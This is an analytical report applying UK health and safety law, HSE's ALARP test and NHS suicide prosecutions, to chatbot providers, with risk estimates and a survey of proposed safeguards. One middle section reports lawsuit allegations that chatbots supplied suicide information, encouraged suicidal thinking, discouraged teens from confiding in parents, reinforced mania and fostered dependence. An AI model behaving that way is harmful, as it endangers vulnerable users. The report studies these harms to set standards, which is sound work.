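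The sentencing remarks in *Benjamin Aninakwa (BA) and North East London NHS Foundation Trust (NELFT)* (Judiciary, 2025) record 18 incidents between February and June 2015 in which a patient tried to harm herself with the same kind of everyday item. In at least half, she had taken it from the same communal room. The ward had kept the item out of patients' own rooms since opening in 2011, so the judge inferred that the Trust knew of the danger.

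Staff could have kept the communal room locked while the patient was acutely ill. This would have caused little more than inconvenience, because patients had the same facilities in their own rooms. An expert witness for the defence agreed that a temporary lock was not an insurmountable problem and would not have needed senior management's approval. Her care plan already barred her from the room for most of her stay, but staff often failed to enforce it, and many did not know the policy on locking the door. Removing the item from the whole ward, by contrast, would have created hygiene and cleaning problems, and the judge accepted that Aninakwa could not do this on his own authority.

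Much of the argument was about what Aninakwa knew. He told police that he was unaware of incidents unless staff recorded them or told him about them. The judge did not believe he knew so little, and added that ignorance would have been seriously negligent, because he knew she was the only actively suicidal patient on the ward. Three experts estimated that staff had filed formal reports on only 11% to 25% of the incidents that required one. The judge thought some of these estimates might rest on too strict a standard for a busy ward, but still called the underreporting "lamentable". Aninakwa had also rated a recurrence as unlikely on two of the three forms about this item, the second time after the tenth such incident in seven weeks.

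The defence also argued that serious harm had never been likely, because staff had always stepped in. A prosecution expert replied that staff could not guarantee they would step in every time, and that a single failure might be fatal. The judge found that the likelihood of serious harm was medium, at least until about a month before she died.

Her condition had improved by July, and the judge accepted that the hospital no longer needed to restrict her access to the item. The judge also thought it very likely, but could not be sure, that the item had played more than a minimal part in her death. Neither point affected the convictions, because the offence is exposing someone to a risk. The judge fined the Trust £565,000 and gave Aninakwa a suspended six-month prison sentence with 300 hours of unpaid work.

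### Rules that carry over to other duty-holders

In all these cases the patient carried out the final act, but the hospital still had a duty. Cavanagh held that a breach is a "significant cause" of a death if its contribution is more than minimal, negligible or trivial, even if it is not the sole or principal cause. A chatbot provider could therefore not escape responsibility just by pointing out that the user made the final decision or was already ill. However, these patients were in hospital because they were ill, and a court might give more weight to the choice of a competent adult at home.

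Courts found risks foreseeable from warnings published by the authorities, the hospitals' own records and complaints from staff. In *R v Southern Health NHS Foundation Trust* (2018), Stuart-Smith sentenced a trust that had ignored its head of health and safety, who had called its safety management "dysfunctional" before resigning. The lack of a national policy on the item in question did little to help the London trust. The judge in that case applied the standards of 2015 and asked for "reasonable and not optimal" care, but the trust had failed to deal with a serious problem it already knew about. So a chatbot provider could not safely wait for an official standard before acting on dangerous conversations it had already found.

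The hardest failures to defend were those that would have been cheap to fix. Southern Health's assessors had identified the hazard that later killed a patient, but scored it at 300, when only scores above 500 required urgent attention. The judge thought the correct score was at least 1,000. Eliminating the hazard would have cost "a mere £55". There were similar hazards in about 20 other places, so if each had cost the same to fix, the Trust could have fixed them all for less than £1,200. At that price, the disproportion factor hardly matters. The Trust was fined a total of £2 million for this offence and another involving a different patient.

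Not every prosecution succeeds. In March 2024 a court acquitted Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust over the death of an 18-year-old inpatient. BBC News' *Trust cleared of care failing over teenager's death* reports that the judge found "overwhelming evidence that the trust provided safe care". The charge came under separate healthcare regulations, which the Care Quality Commission (CQC) enforces in England. Another CQC prosecution of the same trust led to a £60,000 fine over a patient's death. The trust knew that the patient had tried to harm themselves in a similar way only days earlier.

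HSE may not bring many more section 3 cases of this kind in England, because since April 2015 it has left most incidents that harm hospital patients there to the CQC.

### How far a chatbot resembles a hospital ward

The most obvious difference is that a hospital can lock a door, search a room and stop a detained patient from leaving, while a chatbot provider controls only its own service. The provider's duty is therefore narrower, but it still exists. The hospitals were convicted over hazards they controlled, and the equivalent for a provider would be the chatbot's replies and the app's features. The hospitals' duty did not depend on formal detention, since the Essex wards also held vulnerable patients who were not detained.

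A hospital also knows who its patients are. The London trust had the woman's diagnosis, years of notes and a detailed second opinion, while a chatbot provider may have only an email address and a false age. Prediction is unreliable even with a full medical history. Guidance published alongside the *Annual report 2026 summary* (2026) from NCISH, a national inquiry into suicide based at the University of Manchester, warns that risk scales and tools "should not be used to predict suicide risk".

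But a prosecutor does not always need to show that the duty-holder could have identified the person at risk. The London case was about one patient whom staff knew to be suicidal, while the Essex case was about everyone who passed through the wards over more than ten years. Cavanagh said it was "inevitable" that some of them would die if the hazards remained, even though many would never attempt suicide. A prosecutor could use the London approach against a provider that ignored one user's repeated and explicit statements, and the Essex approach against a provider that released a model with a known tendency to encourage suicidal users.

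The Essex approach is harder to apply to a chatbot because most users are not at risk. Locking one room in London would have inconvenienced about 20 patients for a few months. A safeguard in a popular chatbot can affect millions of people, including some who talk about suicide because of bereavement, research or fiction. The sacrifice is therefore larger, and a provider could fairly compare it to the living conditions that Cavanagh said hospitals must consider.

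Another difference is that these prosecutions concerned physical objects. An inspector can see whether a dangerous fitting is still on the wall, but a chatbot's harmful reply may depend on a hundred earlier messages and never recur in quite the same form. Cavanagh expressly left counselling out of the Essex case, and HSE does not generally investigate clinical judgement, so the cases offer little guidance on what a chatbot should say to someone who is suicidal. However, a chatbot can actively add to the danger by arguing with the user, agreeing that life is hopeless or discouraging them from seeking help, so the case for requiring its provider to remove the hazard seems at least as strong as it is for a hospital with a dangerous fitting.

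A chatbot provider cannot send a nurse into a user's room, so the law could not reasonably expect it to. But nurses repeatedly rescued the woman in London, and a chatbot user at home may have nobody to do the same, which makes it more important to prevent dangerous replies.

Conversation logs probably strengthen the duty more than anything else. The London ward relied on busy staff to write up each incident, and they usually didn't file the formal report. A chatbot provider that keeps its logs has the full text of every conversation and can search for patterns that no ward manager could see. Privacy law may restrict how it searches, but a provider that chose never to look would struggle to argue that it didn't know of a risk. A provider can also correct a fault for all its users at once, whereas the Essex trust eventually spent £1.9 million on replacing windows alone.

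On these precedents, a provider would be most exposed to liability if a recurring fault had appeared in its logs or been reported by its staff, and it had failed to make a cheap correction. It would have a much better defence if the chatbot gave one unforeseeable bad reply to a user who had shown no sign of distress.

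## Describing and estimating the risk from a deployed chatbot

To estimate the risk, an assessor has to work out how a chatbot could contribute to a death or injury, and how often it does. Lawsuits over users' deaths provide plenty of evidence about how it could happen but almost no evidence about how often. Prevalence figures help with estimating frequency, but they count people who may be in danger rather than people whom a chatbot has harmed.

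### Five ways a chatbot can contribute

Each safeguard blocks only some of the pathways to harm, so an assessor should consider each pathway separately. For example, a filter on dangerous information doesn't protect a user who has given up their friends for a chatbot. The accounts below are allegations by families and other plaintiffs, and no court appears to have decided after a trial that a chatbot caused a user's death.

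A chatbot can supply dangerous information. That is one of the claims in *Raine v OpenAI*, an ongoing lawsuit and the best-known case against ChatGPT's maker. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. They believe ChatGPT told him about methods and encouraged his suicidal ideation, according to the encyclopaedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI had already paid much of the cost of a safeguard in order to protect copyright. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

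A chatbot can encourage self-harm without giving any practical information. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT steered him towards philosophy without his asking, until he believed that living meant suffering and that dying would set him free. The family sued OpenAI in October 2026. If their account is accurate, users who are not in distress when they start using a chatbot can also be at risk, and a safeguard triggered only when the user mentions suicide would start too late.

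The same case illustrates a missed disclosure. The family alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that weeks later he asked for help with a task he said was for after his death, and that ChatGPT allegedly complied. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another suit, filed by June 2026, in which a mother blames ChatGPT's design for the death of her daughter, who had confided in it the night she died.

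A missed disclosure is harder to count as harm than the other pathways, because a chatbot that fails to help may leave the user no worse off than not using it. But the user is worse off if they would otherwise have told a person. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody can know whether she would have told one of them if she hadn't had a chatbot.

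Discouraging contact with other people raises risk more directly. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT dissuaded him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that does this weakens one of the few protections a user at home has.

The last pathway is dependence, which builds up over weeks or months and may not show in any single reply. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on *Game of Thrones*, Dawn reported. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms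 that ABC 17 News reported were not immediately available. Dependence can endanger adults too. *'Tell Everyone'* (Cole, 2026) describes Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

Some cases don't fit neatly into any of the five pathways. Carroll (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, while a related state case went ahead. An assessor might treat reinforcement of mania or delusions as a sixth pathway, since a user can be in great danger without ever mentioning suicide.

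### Where the lawsuits stand

Most of the claims against OpenAI are now in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which a judge ordered at the end of January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen by late July and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. The San Francisco Focal put the number at 33 on 1 December. Not all of the cases involve a death.

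The judge has yet to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI says. Swift expects the litigation to last for years, so an assessor working now can't wait for its findings. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, and the harms they allege include promoting, assisting or failing to discourage suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

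These complaints are mainly useful to an assessor for establishing what is reasonably foreseeable. After *Garcia* and *Raine*, no provider could plausibly say it had never thought of users becoming dependent on a chatbot, or of a chatbot discouraging a teenager from talking to his parents.

### How many users are exposed

The best public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week, around 0.15% of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The share of messages is lower, despite the broader definition, presumably because even users in crisis send many messages about other things.

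ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them would be about 1.2 million people. The calculations from here on use an invented company, the example provider, with 10 million weekly users. If its users resembled ChatGPT's, 15,000 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot. It expects its definitions and methods to change, so later figures may not be comparable with these. It also says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

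Even a low false-positive rate can substantially inflate an estimate of how many users are suicidal. Suppose that 10,000 of the example provider's users are planning or intending suicide in a given week, and that its detection software finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 8,000 people correctly and about 7,000 wrongly. The resulting estimate of 15,000 would be 50% too high, and nearly half the people flagged would not be suicidal. The software would also miss 2,000 people who were. These error rates are made up, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones.

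The figure may also be too low because it leaves out users who show only implicit signs and those who never mention suicide to the chatbot. About half of people who die by suicide deny any intent to their doctors in the weeks or month before, according to Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, an opinion piece against holding providers liable. People may be franker with a chatbot than with a doctor, but surely not everyone is.

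An assessor should count users who show signs of dependence separately. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For the example provider, that would be 15,000 and 7,000 people. The groups overlap, so the assessor should not add them together.

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor any of its competitors appears to have published a newer estimate on the same basis. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will count referrals rather than people, and an operator could raise its number by showing the helpline more readily.

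A hand-checked sample of a provider's own logs would give a better estimate than any other company's average, so the provider should not simply adopt OpenAI's percentage. A companion chatbot marketed to lonely people could easily have several times ChatGPT's rate, and a coding assistant might have a small fraction of it.

### Why exposure is not risk

Most of those 15,000 people would have been suicidal without the chatbot. Some would have died without it, and some may be alive because of it. The number that ALARP needs is the difference the chatbot makes:

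Extra deaths a year = *N* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Here *N* is the average number of people in the exposed group at any time, *r*₁ is their yearly death rate with the chatbot as it is, and *r*₀ is the rate the same people would have had without it. *N* is 15,000 for the example provider. The number of different people in the group over a year could be anywhere from 15,000, if the same people are in it every week, to 780,000, if everyone is new each week.

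Nobody can observe *r*₀ directly. A rough assumption is 0.5% a year, which is about the rate British researchers have found in the year after a hospital visit for self-harm. That is probably too high for people whom software has identified only from their words. At 0.5%, 75 people in the group would die in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

Seventy-five families might then find a recent conversation about suicide on a relative's phone. Some of those conversations would contain dreadful replies, which the families might naturally blame. The families might be right in particular cases, but such transcripts don't prove that the chatbot raised the death rate.

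### What could supply the missing number

The lawsuits amount to a case series, a collection of individual cases with no comparison group. A full transcript can show who first raised the subject of death, whether the user hesitated, and what the chatbot did next, which makes it good evidence of how harm might happen. However, lawyers choose cases with terrible outcomes and damning transcripts, so the lawsuits leave out conversations after which the user felt better.

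The number of lawsuits could overstate or understate the harm. It includes cases in which the chatbot may have made no difference, and leaves out every death where the family never saw the conversation or never found a lawyer. ChatGPT has 800 million users, 80 times as many as the example provider, so 33 lawsuits would scale down to about 0.4 for that provider. A mid-sized provider could therefore be causing deaths for years without being sued.

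Coroners are more independent. In England and Wales, an inquest can draw on medical records and witnesses as well as the phone, and if the evidence reveals a risk of future deaths, the coroner must report it to whoever could act. But an inquest does not decide who is liable, and it begins with a death, so it can't show how many similar users survived. Nobody appears to have published a count of inquests in which a chatbot played a part. In the Habib case, according to Tech Justice Law, police in Lebanon found no family or emotional cause for the death. That makes the family's account more plausible, but it is not a finding that ChatGPT was responsible.

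A cohort study would follow many people and compare death rates between those who used a chatbot and those who did not. The main problem is that people in distress may be more likely to turn to chatbots, in which case users would die more often even if chatbots were harmless. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing the same provider's users before and after a change of model, since the change reaches everyone, whatever their state of mind. They would also have to link accounts to death records, which is difficult if the provider holds only an email address. As of early December 2026, no such study linking chatbot use to recorded suicides appears to have been published.

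Even with perfect records, a provider might not be able to tell whether its chatbot raised the death rate. If the example provider expects 75 deaths a year in the exposed group, chance alone will often move the total by 9 or so in either direction. A chatbot that raised the death rate by 20% would cause 15 extra deaths, which the provider could not confidently distinguish from chance. On the same assumptions, OpenAI would expect about 6,000 deaths among its 1.2 million exposed users, with a chance variation of under 80. It could easily detect a 20% rise, which would be 1,200 extra deaths, but a 2% rise, or 120 extra deaths, would still be hard to detect. Only the company with the most users could therefore detect such a rise alone, and smaller providers would have to pool their data.

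Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to use a chatbot, but suicide is too rare to study in a trial of ordinary size, and no ethics committee would let researchers give suicidal people a chatbot they believed to be dangerous. Researchers can instead measure precursors of harm. In a trial published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks and measured outcomes including loneliness and emotional dependence, but not suicide. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

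Techdirt uses this lack of knowledge to argue against liability, saying that the science isn't clear enough to identify which conversation caused which outcome. That is a serious objection to blaming a provider for a particular death, but a much weaker one to a duty to reduce risk. The convictions in the London hospital case, for instance, did not depend on proof that the hazard had caused the patient's death.

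### Evidence that chatbots help

The estimate could also be negative, because chatbots seem to help some suicidal users. The most cited evidence is a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 users said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. Techdirt cites the study to support its argument but concedes that the data are a few years old and self-reported.

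Thirty in 1,000 is 3%, which would be 300,000 of the example provider's 10 million users. But at a suicide rate of about 10 per 100,000 a year, which is typical of many rich countries, only about 1,000 of the 10 million would be expected to die by suicide in a year. So most of the 30 can't have been people who would otherwise have died, unless Replika's users were at extraordinarily high risk. They may well have had suicidal thoughts that the chatbot eased, which is still worth a lot. A survey of users also can't include anyone who has died, and it is likely to miss people who stopped using the app because it made them feel worse.

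Techdirt also cites a study of people aged 12 to 21, in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice and more than 92% of those users found it helpful. This shows that young people value the advice, but not that it was safe, since someone in a crisis may find it helpful when a chatbot agrees with them. The strongest argument for chatbots is that they are available at 3am and many people will tell them things they are too ashamed to tell a doctor, which has probably prevented some deaths.

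These benefits do not automatically cancel out the harms in an ALARP assessment. Suppose a chatbot prevents 20 deaths a year and contributes to 10. It does more good than harm, but if the provider could prevent those 10 deaths and still prevent the other 20, the net benefit would not justify failing to do so. An assessor should therefore estimate the harm separately, and count lost benefit against a safeguard only where the safeguard would drive away people the chatbot was helping.

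### The most vulnerable users and everyone else

For the example provider, the extra deaths might plausibly equal between 0.2% and 20% of the 75 that would happen anyway. No study supports either end of that range. The low end applies if dangerous replies are rare and seldom change what a user does, and the high end applies if they are common or if dependence on the chatbot does real damage. The table shows what each assumption implies.

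| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths as a share of the 75 | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| Extra deaths a year | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Yearly risk to someone in the exposed group all year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average yearly risk across all 10 million users | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 670,000 |

An assessor could draw opposite conclusions from the last two rows, even though they describe the same deaths. HSE's 2001 guidance suggested an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should have to tolerate, and 1 in a million as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. HSE did not have chatbots in mind, but the comparison is useful. Averaged over all users, the middle estimate is well inside the broadly acceptable region. For someone who remains suicidal all year, the middle estimate is at the limit of what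 is tolerable, and the high estimate is ten times that limit.

The average is the wrong figure for judging whether the risk to an individual is tolerable, because nearly all of those 10 million people are in no danger. A provider could lower the average and make its chatbot look safer by signing up more people who are in no danger, without protecting anyone at risk. Within the exposed group, the risk is probably concentrated further among children, people with psychosis and people who talk to the chatbot for hours a day.

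Total risk matters too, because a safeguard's benefit depends on how many deaths it prevents. An expensive safeguard would prevent very little harm at a provider with 100 users, even if the service exposed one of them to serious danger, but it would protect thousands of the example provider's users.

### Passing on a range

The assessor should use the whole range of 0.15 to 15 extra deaths a year in the later steps. Using only the middle estimate of 1.5 would hide how little anyone knows and would tend to understate the risk. If the three estimates were equally likely, the average would be 5.55 deaths a year, nearly four times the middle one, because the high estimate is so much larger than the other two.

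A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent between 0.075 and 7.5 deaths a year. The provider should adopt it if it is cheap enough to be required even at 0.075, and can reject it if its cost would be grossly disproportionate even at 7.5. The decision depends on the true figure only for safeguards between these limits, where better evidence may be worth paying for. Better prevalence figures would not help much, because even a twofold error in the 15,000 is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about the chatbot's effect.

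Non-fatal harm needs a separate estimate. Researchers often assume about 20 suicide attempts for every death, which would give between 3 and 300 extra attempts a year. That ratio may not hold for harm connected with chatbots. It also leaves out self-harm without suicidal intent, which can't be usefully estimated from either OpenAI's figures or the lawsuits.

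## Deciding what counts as good practice for chatbots

HSE's method starts from good practice, so an assessor has to know what that means for a chatbot before judging any single safeguard. Good practice is already written down for boilers and scaffolding, but the roughly dozen organisations that have said what chatbot providers should do disagree on some important points.

### How HSE recognises good practice

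A precaution counts as good practice only once HSE has recognised it, even if it is already sensible and widespread. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a guide for inspectors, explains how HSE recognises good practice.

The strongest source of good practice that HSE accepts is an Approved Code of Practice. Following one is enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers, and a court will find a duty-holder who did not follow it at fault unless they complied with the law in some other way. HSE also relies on its own guidance, and it may recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as ISO, and guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution. An unwritten practice can also count if an industry has clearly settled on it.

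Whatever its source, the practice must take account of the risk, the sacrifice needed to reduce it and what is technically feasible, and it must be specific about what to do and when. It should also rely as far as possible on eliminating the hazard or controlling it at source, rather than on procedures and protective equipment, which fail when somebody forgets to use them.

That preference gives a rough ranking of chatbot safeguards. A provider controls the hazard at source if it trains the model not to encourage suicide, or never offers a character that would. Software that blocks a dangerous reply is more like a guard on a machine. Having staff review alerts is a procedure, and a helpline number is closest to a hard hat, since it protects only the users who choose to use it. The ranking is imperfect because training makes a bad reply less likely but can't rule it out. Still, a standard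 consisting only of helpline numbers would probably fail HSE's tests, however many companies followed it.

Under HSE's rules, an alternative to good practice must be at least as effective. If good practice were to display a helpline whenever a user mentions suicide, a provider could connect the user to a counsellor instead, but it would need evidence that this worked at least as well.

The other rule is that a high standard does not become ALARP just because a few employers have adopted it. HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. In its staff guide, HSE calls the opposite view a fallacy and tells inspectors not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. A company may also drop its own higher standard and return to the recognised one.

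Following recognised good practice can protect a duty-holder for a long time. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a hearing-loss case, most of the judges accepted that an ordinary employer could rely for years on the noise limit in a 1972 official code, even though some workers lost some hearing at levels below it.

HSE also expects new installations to meet current good practice from the start, while owners of existing installations need only upgrade them so far as is reasonably practicable. A chatbot provider that replaces its model every few months could rarely claim the leniency that HSE gives to existing installations.

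### Official guidance

HSE does not appear to have published a code or guidance for chatbots. The closest official documents are Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025) summarises. Under the codes, search services should show crisis prevention information when someone searches for suicide or suicide methods. Services where users share content should train their moderators to recognise illegal suicide and self-harm material and take it down quickly. These services should also keep such material out of children's feeds and direct children to support if they search for it or post it.

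In June 2026 Ofcom extended these measures to the new priority offence of encouraging serious self-harm, according to Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026). Ofcom also added research on chatbots to its register of risks. However, the measures are designed for posts, feeds and search results. They give little guidance on what a chatbot should say to someone who wants to die, and many standalone chatbots are outside the Act.

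That may change, because the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport is consulting on what newly covered chatbots should be required to do, and Ofcom could then write a code for them. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published in November, is a discussion paper on AI companions and imposes no requirements.

The government's product-safety guidance for education is more relevant to dependence. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes it as warning against systems that imply they have emotions, cultivate personal relationships with users or prolong use. HSE can recognise another department's guidance, but a provider of a general chatbot could say that this guidance does not apply because it covers products for education.

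### What charities, clinicians and standards bodies want

*AI Chatbots* (2026), by the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans, says that children should have no access to emotionally responsive companion chatbots. It would allow adults simulated relationships only for practising particular skills, such as communication, and would rule out simulated friendship, romance or therapy. These limits would end most companion chatbots in their current form. Samaritans also asks Ofcom to publish dedicated chatbot guidance, so it evidently doesn't regard its own recommendations as a substitute for official ones.

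The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) focuses more on what happens after a chatbot recognises a crisis. *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* (2026), IASP's report on an event held alongside the World Health Assembly, sets out a shared priority of a properly funded handoff to a trained person, "rather than a disclaimer or a list of hotlines". A speaker from Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, said that platforms already refer people to human services without coordination, clinical standards or money for the services that receive them. According to IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, the association has a taskforce whose work includes guidance for the technology sector.

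In 2025, a coalition of suicide prevention clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience wrote to OpenAI and other companies. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist in the coalition, describes the letter in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). The coalition wants a chatbot to make clear that it is a machine whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts, and to direct the user consistently to trusted people and crisis lines. Whiteside adds that a chatbot should always refuse to advise on methods, and should teach simple ways of getting through the next few minutes, such as paced breathing.

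Other professionals would allow much less. Three Irish bodies representing 14,300 mental health professionals want a complete ban on AI "therapy", according to IACP's *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’* (2026). The American Psychological Association (2025) advises people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy. These positions need not conflict with Whiteside's, because a breathing exercise is not a course of therapy, but nobody has defined the boundary between the two.

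In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the Jed Foundation, an American charity for young people's mental health, asks companies to switch off streaks, game-like rewards and personalised notifications for young users. Agnew, Moore and colleagues, a group of researchers that includes a psychiatrist, want companies to report on their safety protocols and open their models to external auditors.

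The most formal candidate is a technical standard, IEEE 7014.1-2026, which the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026. It contains 29 recommendations for general-purpose AI that imitates empathy. McStay, who chaired the working group, says they include telling users at the start that the system has no feelings behind its replies, repeating this in long sessions, detecting early signs of dependency and directing distressed users to human help. HSE might recognise a standards body like IEEE, and experts spent about two years reaching consensus on the text. But the standard focuses more on emotional reliance than on suicide, and McStay says it will have little effect until regulators refer to it.

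The mental health company Spring Health has developed VERA-MH, a suicide-safety benchmark for chatbots. A benchmark measures a chatbot's performance and does not prescribe particular safeguards, though a regulator could use one to set a minimum score. Bentley et al. (2026) studied an earlier version and say that updated versions will need external validation.

No British regulator appears to have adopted any of these documents as a standard for chatbots.

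### What the companies do

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares several developers' public policies as of February 2026. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote it for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies, universities and charities. The policies differed greatly, though they may well have changed since.

- **OpenAI** trains ChatGPT to respond with empathy and direct the user to professional care. ChatGPT may also offer "grounding" exercises, which turn the user's attention to their immediate surroundings. Teenagers get extra protections.
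- **Anthropic** runs detection software that displays a crisis banner when a conversation involves suicide or self-harm. It also tests whether its model, Claude, agrees with a user's hopeless thoughts, and restricts Claude to adults.
- **Google** has Gemini show crisis resources and stop the conversation if a message seems very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Parents can control how younger children use it.
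- **Meta** gives outside developers who use its Llama models a filter that can block replies encouraging self-harm, but leaves them to decide whether to switch it on. It has a separate safety policy for teenagers.

In October 2025, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced the most drastic change for children, an end to open-ended chats for under-18s. It also shows a helpline message when a user types certain phrases about suicide or self-harm.

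Some developers have published much less. Saltz and Leibowicz found nothing about suicide or self-harm in the terms of use of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to human support, rather than giving them the details of an outside service.

### Where the lists agree

The table sorts the main safeguards by how much support they have among these organisations and companies, based on what they recommend or do. It does not show how well each safeguard works.

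| Safeguard | Support | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to encourage suicide or describe methods | Nearly all | Meta leaves part of this to outside developers |
| Signposting to a crisis line or other human help | Nearly all | Many clinicians consider a phone number too little |
| Extra protection for under-18s | Nearly all | Ranges from parental controls to a complete ban |
| Reminding users that they are talking to a machine | Some | The clinicians' coalition and the IEEE standard |
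| Making the model less ready to agree with users | Some | Anthropic and the IEEE standard |
| Detecting signs of dependence | Some | The IEEE standard; Samaritans wants Ofcom to monitor it |
| Switching off streaks and similar features for young users | Some | Mainly youth charities |
| Handing the user directly to a trained person | Some | IASP and several clinicians, but no company as of February 2026 |
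| External audits | Some | Mainly researchers |
| Ending the conversation when suicide comes up | Disputed | Google's policy, but many clinicians want the chatbot to keep talking |
| Offering coping exercises | Disputed | OpenAI and Whiteside are in favour; others fear it will pass for therapy |
| Banning simulated friendship and romance for adults | Disputed | Samaritans is in favour; companion companies sell exactly this |
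| Calling emergency services | Disputed | OpenAI declined in 2025, citing privacy; some helplines do it |

The first three rows show agreement, but only in general terms. A company would meet the second row's standard whether its chatbot just displays a phone number or stays with the user until they call it. The disputed safeguards tend to be the ones that would change the product most.

### Nobody has the job of recognising it

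HSE usually settles good practice by consulting employers, unions, trade associations and other government departments until they reach a consensus. Nobody with legal authority has done this for chatbots. Two professors who train therapists complained in the Tampa Bay Times that developers had few best practices to guide them (*GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires*, July 2026).

HSE could start the process itself, but it knows little about chatbots and generally leaves consumer products to others. Ofcom is better placed. Once new regulations bring standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act, a provider that follows an Ofcom code would count as complying with the duties the code covers. But those duties would concern only illegal content, so a code might not deal with dependence. A code also would not automatically settle what section 3 of the 1974 Act requires, though a court would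 probably take it seriously.

Partnership on AI has come closest to the kind of discussion HSE holds. In March 2026 it brought together more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and elsewhere, including people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They broadly agreed that it was not good enough for each company to measure its own system against its own criteria. But Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* says that the infrastructure for coordinated action "does not yet exist", and the organisation cannot bind anyone.

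TechCentral.ie's *Samaritans launch world first guidance for the technology industry* reports that Samaritans wrote guidelines on self-harm and suicide content with government, academics and companies including Facebook and Google. A similar document for chatbots could plausibly be recognised as good practice, but assessors do not yet have one.

### Three ways to set the minimum

An assessor could treat whatever most companies do as the minimum. This standard is easy to check, gives providers fair warning, and requires only what the industry has already shown to be feasible. A start-up with no clinical staff could copy its larger competitors. HSE's willingness to recognise settled, unwritten practice gives this approach some support.

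The companies being judged would set their own standard. Each saves money if none of them moves first, so the minimum can stay low without any conspiracy. In the classic example, the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available safeguard. The case doesn't bind British courts, but its reasoning fits HSE's rule that an industry's practice must pass HSE's tests before it counts as good practice.

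For chatbots, common practice would amount to little more than refusing the most dangerous requests, displaying a helpline and adding some protection for children. It would settle none of the disputed questions, because companies handle them differently.

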